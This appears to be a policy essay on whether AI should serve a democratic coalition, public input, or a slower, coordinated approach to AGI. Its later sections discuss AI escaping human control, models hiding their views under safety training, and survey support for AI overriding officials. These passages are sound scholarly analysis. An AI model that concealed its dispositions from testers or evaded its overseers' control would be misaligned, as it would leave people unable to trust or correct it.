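The companies' interests also differ. The AI Now Institute admits that the race has become a "double-edged sword", because export controls closed a large market to Nvidia and angered Oracle. Nvidia has since promoted "sovereign AI", its term for countries building their own systems, and it would sell them the chips. Commercial interest can therefore explain the slogans about both a democratic coalition and national independence, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Companies didn't shape the debate alone.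 He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, attribute the AI cold war narrative largely to officials and policy experts, who see AI as central to national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for the same pattern in Congress. She studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of their testimony by theme. The three recurring ideas were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and what she calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

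Leach's best evidence is that senators took up the industry's language. An Nvidia executive spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead", but Senator Chris Coons had already worried aloud about AI that would spread the Chinese system, so it would be hard to say that only companies cared about the lead. But Leach gives representative examples rather than counts, so her study can't show how common AI nationalism was, and she doesn't mention a second person checking her classification. She also writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, although her own list has 21 names. The list describes eight of them simply as industry and gives five more a partial or former industry label, including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics who wanted stronger regulation. She doesn't explain which of these five she counted.

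Leach concludes that this way of talking shut out criticism and favoured light regulation, but the record is more mixed. At the first hearing Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, and in September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, published a licensing plan with the Republican Josh Hawley. Congress didn't pass it. Leach may be right that patriotic arguments helped defeat such plans, but to show this she would have to look at what happened after the hearings.

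### From "democratic" to "American"

The complaint about substitution concerns a gap in the argument, not the motives of people who repeat it. The argument usually goes that AI should respect free expression and limit the power of governments, that the United States is a democracy, that American AI will therefore do both, and that American AI should therefore win. The third claim doesn't follow from the second, because a company in a democracy can build and sell tools for censors.

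Coons had not yet made that jump. He told the subcommittee that China insisted on AI that reinforced the Communist Party's core values, and asked how to promote AI that "strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". He was describing what the systems would do, though he included open markets, which voters in a democracy are free to reject. OpenAI did make the jump in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which mentions China more than 30 times, according to Transformer. OpenAI hoped that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Each phrase joins a nationality to a political character, so the contrast leaves no room for an American system used for censorship or a democratic system built in Seoul.

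Laws passed by other democracies then become part of the problem. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". One of Leach's witnesses, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia, was more careful. He cited a scholar who distinguishes China's state-driven approach to regulation from Europe's rights-driven one and America's market-driven one, and he warned senators only against China's. Europe's and America's approaches both belong to democracies, so choosing America's over Europe's isn't choosing democracy over dictatorship.

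Others have dropped the word "democratic" altogether. In January 2025 Trump ordered that American policy should "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote prosperity, security and human flourishing. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". In 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, that would make a standard set by a democratic ally such as Canada a threat. Bessent stated the national aim openly, so critics can't accuse him of presenting it as a universal one.

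The perceived danger narrowed in the same way. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, described how concern about misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern about China around 2021 and 2022. That focus may be reasonable, since China is the strongest authoritarian state, but it takes attention away from misuse by a friendly monarchy or an elected government.

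One way to test any of these texts is to replace "democratic" with "American-made" and see whether the recommendations change. Hardly anything would change in OpenAI's 2025 plans, which allowed a country without competitive elections to be a partner and treated the European Parliament's laws as an obstacle. Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay would change quite a lot, because he wants coalition members to renounce AI repression, and an American government that used AI to spy on its critics would break his rules. The complaint that the target is American is therefore much stronger against OpenAI than against Amodei. A practical reply is that supporting the democratic side means supporting American companies as long as nearly all the leading laboratories are American or Chinese. That is a fair reason for a temporary policy, but anyone who supports the policy for that reason should be pleased if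 France or South Korea catches up.

### Which American values?

Even if the target is American, someone still has to say what American values require of a chatbot, and the last two presidents gave conflicting answers. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered that AI policy be consistent with his administration's dedication to "advancing equity and civil rights". Donald Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office, and in July 2025 he signed one called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

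Under Trump's order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means developers don't deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The complaint behind the order had some basis, since in February 2024 Google's image generator drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War, and Google apologised and suspended the feature.

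Few people in any democracy would object to the two principles as stated. But Trump's example of dogma came from only one side. He named diversity, equity and inclusion, in which he included concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a housing official asks a chatbot why Black Americans are less likely to own their homes. A full answer would mention that federal agencies once marked Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages, and that many researchers call the lasting effects systemic racism while others dispute the term. A supplier worried about its contract might leave that out, making the answer less truthful and no more neutral.

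The implementing rules are milder than the order's title suggests. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, told agencies to collect documents from suppliers, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and to make sure that users could report bad answers. It didn't list correct answers, but a supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its system. The rules cover only what the government buys, and a government may choose its own tools. But companies usually train one main model for all their customers, so a condition set by their largest potential buyer may affect everyone. A future president could also keep both principles word for word and substitute a different dogma, such as climate scepticism.

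Vice President JD Vance had already made this argument abroad, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that AI must stay free of "ideological bias". He warned other governments against technology deals with authoritarian states. He also criticised the European Union's rules for online platforms, saying that protecting a child from a predator online was different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. Vance treated both Chinese censorship and European regulation as threats to free expression, though not to the same degree.

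Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the same summit that AI needed people's confidence and had to be safe. She defended the EU's AI Act for giving the whole union one set of rules, though she agreed that Europe should cut red tape. When Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules that August, the Commission replied that Europe had a sovereign right to regulate in line with its democratic values. So Washington and Brussels were each defending democratic values against the other. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, while China and India signed it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described "deep fractures" in international AI governance.

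Vance had a point. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes", and officials who decide what endangers an election may be tempted to protect the parties in power. Europeans can answer that elected legislators passed the law and that courts can review how the Commission uses it. Both sides agree that citizens should be free to criticise their governments, but they disagree about the limits of free expression. Their dispute badly weakens the national reading of "democratic values", since neither Washington nor Brussels can claim that its own limits are simply what democracy requires. It weakens the procedural reading much less, because that reading lets each country settle the details.

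### Beijing's position

Chinese officials present their own position as the universal one. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system". It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries, as well as technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, which plainly refers to American chip controls. It also said that suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs.

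In July 2025, three days after the United States published its plan for winning the AI race, Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The plan calls for shared digital infrastructure, open-source cooperation, help for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations, and lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

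In a 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, the Chinese government described its system as "whole-process people's democracy". It argued that no single model of democracy fits every country and that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic. Chinese rules also require AI-generated content to uphold the twelve "core socialist values", one of which is democracy.

The complaints against the American case also apply to China's. China is the main target of the chip controls, so it has as much to gain from opposing exclusive groups as OpenAI has from talking about China. Its officials shift from equality between countries to each government's right to decide what AI may say on its territory. A Vietnamese blogger gains nothing from that equality if the model she uses must obey the people censoring her. China also contradicted its own documents in 2025, when it restricted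 exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and electronics, after years of objecting to barriers in the supply chain. The white paper's test fails on its own terms, because Chinese citizens can't found a party and win an election on the claim that their country isn't democratic.

That is also the main difference between Trump's order and the Chinese content rules. Americans who dislike the order can say so, sue, and vote for a president who will revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's. But Beijing's record doesn't refute its objection to blocs. An Indonesian government that respects its own citizens might fairly ask why it should have worse access to AI because it won't take sides.

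### India, Africa and Brazil

Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, said that an image generator asked for someone writing with the left hand will probably draw a right-handed writer, because training data favours the majority and most of the pictures it learned from show right-handed people. He wanted developers to build unbiased datasets and to "democratise" technology, by which he mainly meant giving poorer countries access to it. In the African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy, governments similarly asked for AI that served African development and reflected African languages and cultures. These are reasonable requests, and neither American nor Chinese leadership would automatically meet them.

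Governments that want AI to reflect their culture may also want it to portray them favourably. In February 2024 Google's chatbot told a user that some experts had characterised Prime Minister Modi's policies as fascist. An Indian minister said the answer broke the law, and the government then advised companies to get permission before releasing undertested models, though it dropped that requirement two weeks later. India has competitive elections, and Indians might well want a model trained on their own languages, but that doesn't mean they want one that protects the prime minister from criticism.

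Brazil's dispute with the United States is the sharpest example of two democracies in conflict. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had refused to comply with orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. The court was investigating attacks on Brazil's democratic institutions after rioters stormed government buildings in the capital in January 2023. X complied, and the court lifted the block in October. X's owner, Elon Musk, considered the orders censorship. In July 2025, Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the court's orders to American platforms as one reason. Days earlier, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had warned other BRICS leaders that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for the very rich. Critics of the court inside Brazil also thought that a single judge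 had too much power over speech, but they could make that case in Brazil's newspapers and Congress without an American tariff.

### Values with a birthplace

A universalist can accept most of these criticisms and keep her conclusion, because neither an idea's origin nor the behaviour of the people who use it settles whether it is right. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked an audience in Rochester, New York, what the Fourth of July meant to a slave. He called the celebrations a sham, but he also called the principles of the Declaration of Independence "saving principles" and told his listeners to stand by them. The signers had asserted those principles selfishly, and Douglass could use them against slavery only because they applied to more people than the signers had in mind.

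This suggests judging whether a value is universal by whether other people can use it against the speaker, rather than by the speaker's nationality or motives. OpenAI's principle that governments should not use AI to control their citizens passes this test, since an American protester can invoke it against the US government as easily as a Uyghur can against the Chinese government. Trump's principle of neutrality also passes, since people can use it against the examples in his own order. "American dominance" fails because other people can't use it against the United States. A government's right to run its internal affairs also fails, because a citizen it has imprisoned can't use it against that government.

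Other countries have written democratic values into their own agreements. Peru proposed the Inter-American Democratic Charter after its president, Alberto Fujimori, fled the country in a corruption scandal. The governments of the Americas adopted it in 2001, declaring that their peoples "have a right to democracy". The African Union adopted the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance in 2007, in which governments committed themselves to the "universal values and principles of democracy". Some of those governments have since rigged elections, and soldiers have overthrown others. But the Union has suspended several countries after coups, and an opposition leader in Bamako or Khartoum can cite a text written by Africans. Along with the surveys and Amartya Sen's arguments, these agreements are a good answer to the claim that only Americans want democratic values.

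Ghana's ratification of the African charter doesn't answer the complaint about substitution. The charter commits Ghana to honest elections, but not to buying American models or to believing that they would serve Ghanaian voters better than a model trained by its own universities.

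## The case for asking the public instead of a bloc

A Ghanaian can vote in honest elections and still have no say in how an American or a Chinese chatbot answers her. People who use "democratic AI" in its procedure sense think this is the main problem, and that a coalition of democracies wouldn't solve it. They call AI democratic when the people it affects help to set its rules, whichever state its maker is in. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that organises public consultations on AI, objected in *Global Dialogues* that a small share of those people make the decisions by default, and called this "a recipe for blind spots, overlooked points of failure, and monoculture". Its case is partly practical, since a team in San Francisco may not know which answers a farmer in Karnataka would find useless. It also rests on the ordinary argument for democracy, that people should have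 a say in rules they have to live with.

### What OpenAI meant in 2023

OpenAI used "democratic" to describe decisions made by the public before it applied the word to a group of states. In May 2023 its non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a "democratic process" as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and "ultimately decide on an outcome" by a transparent method. OpenAI wrote that no individual, company "or even country" should dictate such decisions.

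OpenAI's use of "democratic" changed meaning in the middle of 2024. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), which OpenAI published that January, still used the word to mean public participation, and so did OpenAI's summary of a talk on the grants in April. Altman's op-ed on a US-led coalition appeared in July. The earlier work continued as "collective alignment", the name OpenAI had given a new research team in January. A US-led coalition could in principle consult the public too, but it is hard to reconcile the 2023 view that no country should dictate how AI behaves with Altman's hope that American leadership would export values.

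Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for the grants, and each of the ten winners had to involve at least 500 people. One team got American participants to agree on guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccines, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. But many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so the result of a vote might not hold for long. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. In the Philippines, a team from the news site Rappler struggled to transcribe discussions because speech-recognition software handled Tagalog and other local languages badly.

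### How votes become a rule

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project took the idea furthest by training a model on the public's rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

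Two of the statements were "AI should be law-abiding" and "The AI should never override the law". To decide which statements to keep, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723, merged those that seemed to repeat each other, and reworded the results as instructions. The two statements about the law became "Choose the response that is as law abiding as possible". An AI model then compared pairs of answers against such instructions, and the researchers used its choices to train the chatbot.

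The multiplication favours statements that both groups like, which stops the larger group from imposing rules that the smaller one dislikes. One group was nearly twice as large as the other, so a statement with 90% support in the larger group and 80% in the smaller would have about 86% support overall. It would score 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and fall just below the cutoff. A statement with 86% support in each group would score 0.74 and pass.

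The organisers' choices affected the result at every stage:

- They left out people who hadn't both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The survey company's tools didn't let them balance the sample by race.
- They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution.
- They set the threshold so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This made the two models easier to compare, but it has nothing to do with how much agreement a rule needs to be legitimate.
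- They decided which statements meant the same thing. A participant who said that AI should never override the law may have feared a machine that put itself above the courts, which is different from wanting a chatbot that never helps anyone break a law.

That merger could matter a great deal abroad, since a model that is "as law abiding as possible" might support a government that bans protests. The public's constitution also included an instruction to respect the human right to freedom, but the researchers left the model to decide which principle should take priority when they conflicted.

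By the researchers' count, the public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers' opening statements included "The AI should act in support of democracy" and another that proposed protecting free speech, but none of the 75 final principles mentions democracy or protects free speech. Anthropic's constitution, which drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, favoured free expression and the right to take part in government. It also had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, while the American public's had none.

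Americans may still want a democratic government. Some participants probably thought a chatbot should stay neutral about politics, and passing on a statement lowered its score as much as disagreeing with it. But public input can't be counted on to produce democratic values, since in this experiment the company's document was closer to them than the public's was.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. That model also explained why the moon landings were real, while the other declined to take a view. It refused to write a scary story, apparently because participants had asked for answers that were "least scary". The researchers had no direct measure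 of whether either model followed its constitution.

### OpenAI's exercise and its successors

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. Around a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

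The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have predicted what people would like, not only what the document required. OpenAI also chose the requests, and its staff decided which changes to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow political messages tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, and postponed allowing erotica for adults.

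OpenAI had a good reason for the first refusal. Participants considered each request on its own, and OpenAI hadn't designed the study to make them think about a campaign that sent each of ten million voters a different message. A company may sometimes protect elections by overruling the public. But the participants had no way to overrule OpenAI when its reasons were worse.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers used the same participants' work to build a dataset of rules for particular questions. For each question, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the full list of what people wanted from the answer and a short list of up to four compatible points. One question asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some people wanted a neutral and culturally respectful tone, and others wanted the answer to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women.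 The short list kept the neutral tone and reduced the criticism to a mention of gender equality. The researchers admitted that the short lists often reflected the biases of the dominant views among participants. In a later test, scores based on the lists matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons, but an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

A single set of rules can suit the average participant but few actual ones. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers leading models gave. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built their training data from an existing values survey with nationally representative samples instead of holding a new consultation. This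 makes it easier to represent countries fairly, but the respondents weren't deciding anything about AI.

### A worldwide sample

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried since 2025 to consult the whole world regularly. In each round of its Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people in around 70 countries answer questions and respond to each other's views, which an AI system translates and groups. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds and more than 6,000 participants. Its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, counts six rounds and more than 10,000 participants, and doesn't explain the difference. The organisation lists Meta, the AI company Cohere and Taiwan's digital ministry among those that have used the findings, but gives no example of a rule that any of them changed as a result.

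Differences in national population are a problem even for a well-designed global sample. If 1,000 places were divided in proportion to population, India and China would together fill more than a third of them and Kenya would get about seven. An organiser could instead give each country the same number, but then a citizen of Estonia would have about a thousand times as much weight as a citizen of India.

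Some of the answers would worry a defender of democracy. In the review, 28% of participants thought an AI system should be able to ignore rules or officials when its calculations pointed to a better result, and 58% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. A low opinion of local politicians isn't a rejection of elections, and 28% is a minority. Still, these answers fit the earlier surveys, in which most people wanted elections but fewer cared about the courts and legislatures that restrain the winners. A worldwide vote would probably support free elections and equal treatment in general terms, but it would be less likely to support the parts of democracy that limit what majorities can do.

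### When the majority is wrong about rights

OpenAI's 2023 questions for the grant teams included whether a chatbot's answers on women's rights and LGBTQ rights should change with the user's location or culture. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 94% of Swedes and 7% of Nigerians said society should accept homosexuality. If Nigerians voted on how a chatbot should answer a gay teenager in Lagos, the majority might tell it to condemn him.

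The law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the Anthropic experiment involved "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly fair, since the scoring protected the smaller of the two groups. But it protected people only if their votes put them in a separate group. Suppose a religious minority made up 3% of each group, and all its members rejected a rule that everyone else supported. The rule would score 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, close to the highest score that any statement received.

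Requiring broader agreement helps only partly, because a group that can block a harmful rule can also block a protective one. If a rule against insulting gay users had 95% support in one group and 60% in the other, it would score 0.57 and fail. The model would then fall back on whatever its developer had already taught it.

Organisers could give more places to the people a rule affects most, as OpenAI suggested in 2023 for questions about minorities. That would ensure someone made the teenager's case, but he could still lose the vote. It would be more reliable to put some rights beyond the vote, as most democratic constitutions do. OpenAI's grants allowed any rule "within the bounds defined by the law", but that limit wouldn't protect him, because Nigerian law punishes gay relationships. Human rights treaties would protect him better. They don't mention sexual orientation, but since 1994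 the UN's Human Rights Committee has held that laws against gay sex breach the right to privacy.

Supporters of public input therefore can't avoid Gabriel's problem of finding principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. They can still argue that the protected list should be short and that the public should decide the rest, such as how a chatbot discusses taxes or whether it volunteers an opinion. They can also ask for a way to change the list. Citizens can amend a constitution and challenge a judge's reasoning, but a chatbot's users have no similar power over its rules unless its developer gives it to them.

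### Who can speak, and who has to listen

Consultation also depends on people being able to say what they think. Huang and colleagues collected no names and identified participants only by random numbers, which was enough in the United States. In Iran or China, a participant might also worry that the authorities were monitoring her phone. She may have read only one side of the question, and seeing other people's statements won't correct that if those people have read the same newspapers. Exiles could speak more freely, but they aren't representative of the people who stayed.

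Leaving out countries that censor their citizens would exclude over a billion people whom AI affects, just as a coalition of democracies would. Including them would let their governments influence the result through fear and censorship. A reasonable compromise would be to ask people everywhere about their needs, such as which languages a chatbot handles badly, but not to treat answers from censored countries as consent to rules about politics. This compromise is based on the idea that a public process can't be fair without free expression, so democratic procedure can't be the only source of democratic values.

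None of these consultations bound the company that paid for or used them. OpenAI said in 2023 that it did not intend the grant teams' results to be binding "at least for now", so they fell short of its own definition of a democratic process, in which people decide. Anthropic told its participants that it would use their rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". It trained a research model on them, but the commercial Claude models kept the company's constitution. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the project to that constitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as an investment in public feedback.

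A developer could go further without giving up all control. Before a vote, it could publish the questions the public would decide, the method of counting and the grounds on which it might refuse the result, and let an outside body judge whether it had followed them. Refusing tailored political messages would then fall under a published exception. Companies could lose customers because of a binding vote, so a government would probably have to require this process.

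Even a binding vote on a model's behaviour would not address most of what worries Dario Amodei. OpenAI limited its grants to questions about how models behave, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their method didn't cover a company's organisational decisions. No organiser asked the public whether a company should build a more powerful model or which governments should be able to buy one, and the Chinese army is unlikely to consult the public about its own use of AI. Public input is therefore an alternative to the coalition mainly for deciding what AI says and who writes its rules. A coalition could require its members' companies to consult users abroad, including those outside the bloc, which would address part of the Ghanaian's complaint without giving a rival any chips.

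## The case against racing for a democratic lead

Public rules for chatbots would matter little if people lost control of later AI systems. Some critics reject the coalition plan for this reason, although they strongly prefer democracy to dictatorship. They think a race for the lead makes loss of control more likely, and that an AI system nobody could stop would be dangerous even if a democracy built it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), published in the same month as Dario Amodei's essay on the entente strategy.

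### A race that both sides lose

Amodei wanted democracies to gain their lead partly by "scaling quickly". Tegmark took this to mean racing to build AGI. He expected China to race in response and both sides to cut corners on safety. In an ordinary arms race, he wrote, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He called this one a "suicide race" because the first country to build AGI would be the first to lose control of it, and both sides would lose massively.

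The argument depends on whether AGI arrives before researchers know how to control it, not on when it arrives. Tegmark thought it would arrive first. Engineers built flying machines before anyone could build a mechanical bird, and he thought they had likewise found it easier to build thinking machines than to understand the brain. He saw two ways to make AGI safe. Researchers could learn to control something much smarter than themselves, for example by proving mathematically that it can't do certain things, or they could give it goals that match humanity's interests and that it would keep as it made itself smarter. He knew of no workable plan for either, and he thought the leading companies spent far less on the problem than on making AI more capable.

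He was unimpressed by the progress companies reported. Most of it, he wrote, came from training models not to say bad things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The comparison assumes that a model already has settled views before it is trained this way, but a language model fresh from its first stage of training doesn't. Still, a developer who tests what a model says can't be sure how it will act once it has more power and less supervision.

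Tegmark also challenged companies to publish their plans for controlling AGI, and said he wouldn't believe any company that claimed to have a secret one. A company that lost the race would still be better off if the winner could control its AGI, so no company would have a good reason to hide a working method from its competitors. This is a good argument that nobody had a solution in 2024, but weaker evidence that nobody will find one in time, which is what Tegmark and his opponents disagree about. Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner both accept that superhuman AI could escape control, but they expect to prevent it.

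### Tool AI

Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use to achieve specific goals. Self-driving cars would qualify, and so would the protein-structure prediction software whose makers had just won a Nobel Prize. Companies could go "full steam ahead" with any tool that met national safety standards, which would be light for harmless products and strict for dangerous ones. AGI would have to wait, like a drug that regulators haven't approved, until its developer could quantify the risk. For comparison, Tegmark cited jet engines, with less than one failure in a million hours, and nuclear reactors, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of meltdown per year. Because AGI might escape before anyone sold it, the standards would also cover development, as existing rules do for experiments that could start a pandemic.

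He expected governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they have for drugs and aircraft. Once the United States and China had both adopted them, they would have reason to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. He thought AGI was worth waiting a couple of decades for, since tool AI could provide most of the benefits in the meantime.

The comparison with drugs is weakest for AGI, where the race matters most. A country that approves a dangerous drug mainly harms its own patients, so its neighbours can ignore the mistake. But a country that secretly builds AGI might gain power over everyone else, or believe that it would, so it has a reason to cheat that drug regulators don't face. The line between tools and AGI is also hard to draw. A program that works by itself for an hour on an accountant's spreadsheets is still a tool, but its developer can extend it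 to work for a week across the whole firm without crossing an obvious boundary.

Tool AI would also suit a dictator. An army can control its drones, and a security service can control software that reads everyone's messages, so both the drones and the software might well pass Tegmark's test. His plan could keep people in charge of AI, but they would include the rulers of police states.

### Will rivals stop?

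Defenders of the coalition answer that China will not stop just because the United States does. Their reasoning often resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two partners in crime separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. A study described in a RAND newsletter found that the United States and China could face the same problem over AGI, because each might fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge.

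Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. If American leaders would rather have AGI alone than have neither country build it, they will race whatever China does. But if they think the winner could easily lose control of AGI, they may prefer that neither country builds it, and race only because they fear that China is racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is much easier to escape because each side will hold back if it can verify that the other is holding back too. Tegmark in effect believes that the two countries are in an assurance game, or would be if their leaders understood the danger. His opponents doubt that the leaders will ever agree about the danger, and a country that holds back alone gets no say in how carefully its rival builds AGI.

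Aschenbrenner, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, wanted to end the race by offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The deal would include a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. That might avoid a war, but China's leaders would have to trust the promise when they were least able to enforce it.

### Loss of control against permanent autocracy

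Defenders of the coalition can also reply that a world without a race is dangerous too. One reader commented under Tegmark's essay that the key question was whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei thought authoritarian rule much more likely.

The choice between racing and coordinating can depend on how bad permanent autocracy would be compared with loss of control, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of loss of control and a 10% risk of permanent autocracy, while coordinating with China to slow down carries risks of 5% and 30%. If loss of control counts as a harm of 1 and permanent autocracy as a harm of *k*, the expected harm is 0.20 + 0.10*k* from racing and 0.05 + 0.30*k* from coordinating. Racing is better only if permanent autocracy is more than 0.75 times as bad as loss of control.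 Someone who thinks it is half as bad should therefore coordinate (an expected harm of 0.20, against 0.25 from racing), while someone who thinks it is nine-tenths as bad should race (0.29, against 0.32 from coordinating).

Changing one figure at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Figure changed | Racing is better only if permanent autocracy is |
|---|---|
| None | more than 0.75 times as bad as loss of control |
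| Coordination has a 20% risk of permanent autocracy, not 30% | more than 1.5 times as bad |
| Racing has a 10% risk of loss of control, not 20% | more than 0.25 times as bad |
| Racing has a 25% risk of permanent autocracy, not 10% | more than 3 times as bad |

Nobody can estimate these risks to within ten percentage points, yet changing one estimate by ten points can reverse the conclusion. Someone who fears that a democracy with a commanding lead in AI would become a dictatorship might use the 25% figure.

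People also disagree about how the harms compare. If loss of control meant extinction, many would think it far worse than permanent autocracy, under which people could still raise children and have friends. Others would say that a dictatorship that could never fall would be nearly as bad, because it would destroy most of what makes the future worth having. People who have lived under a dictatorship may judge it differently from people who haven't.

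### Forty-three simulated races

Nobody has observed an AGI race, but researchers have simulated one. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and drew on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, in which every team takes up to two policy actions, some in secret, and chooses what AI research to do. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

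In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. If racing added a 5% risk of a war half as bad as loss of control, the threshold in the calculation above would rise from 0.75 to 0.875. Teams also stole each other's models and research secrets so often that a lead could disappear in one turn. As Tegmark would expect, no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about AI risk, and some, playing companies, had spent the game lecturing governments about safety.

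The games also support his opponents. Teams agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly in only a few games, and when they did, at least one team usually cheated. The earlier calculation assumed that an agreement would hold. If permanent autocracy is 0.6 times as bad as loss of control, that calculation gives an expected harm of 0.23 for coordination and 0.26 for racing. Suppose that a broken agreement leaves a 20% risk of loss of control and, because the honest side has lost its lead, a 50% risk of permanent autocracy. Its expected harm is then 0.50, and seeking an agreement is better than racing only if the agreement has at least about an 89% chance of holding. On these figures, an agreement would need very good inspections.

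The three facilitators live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values, but over the years they grew more accepting of China winning the race. Players who represented China tended to care about making AI safe, so the risk of an AI catastrophe was often low in the games China won. The facilitators had also watched the losing side start wars because it feared the winner would impose its values forever. They concluded that Western countries would be far better off losing the race and keeping their independence than suffering a global catastrophe. So they came to see an agreement that protected both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. Players who left negotiations until the end usually failed to reach a satisfactory agreement, which counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and offer terms afterwards.

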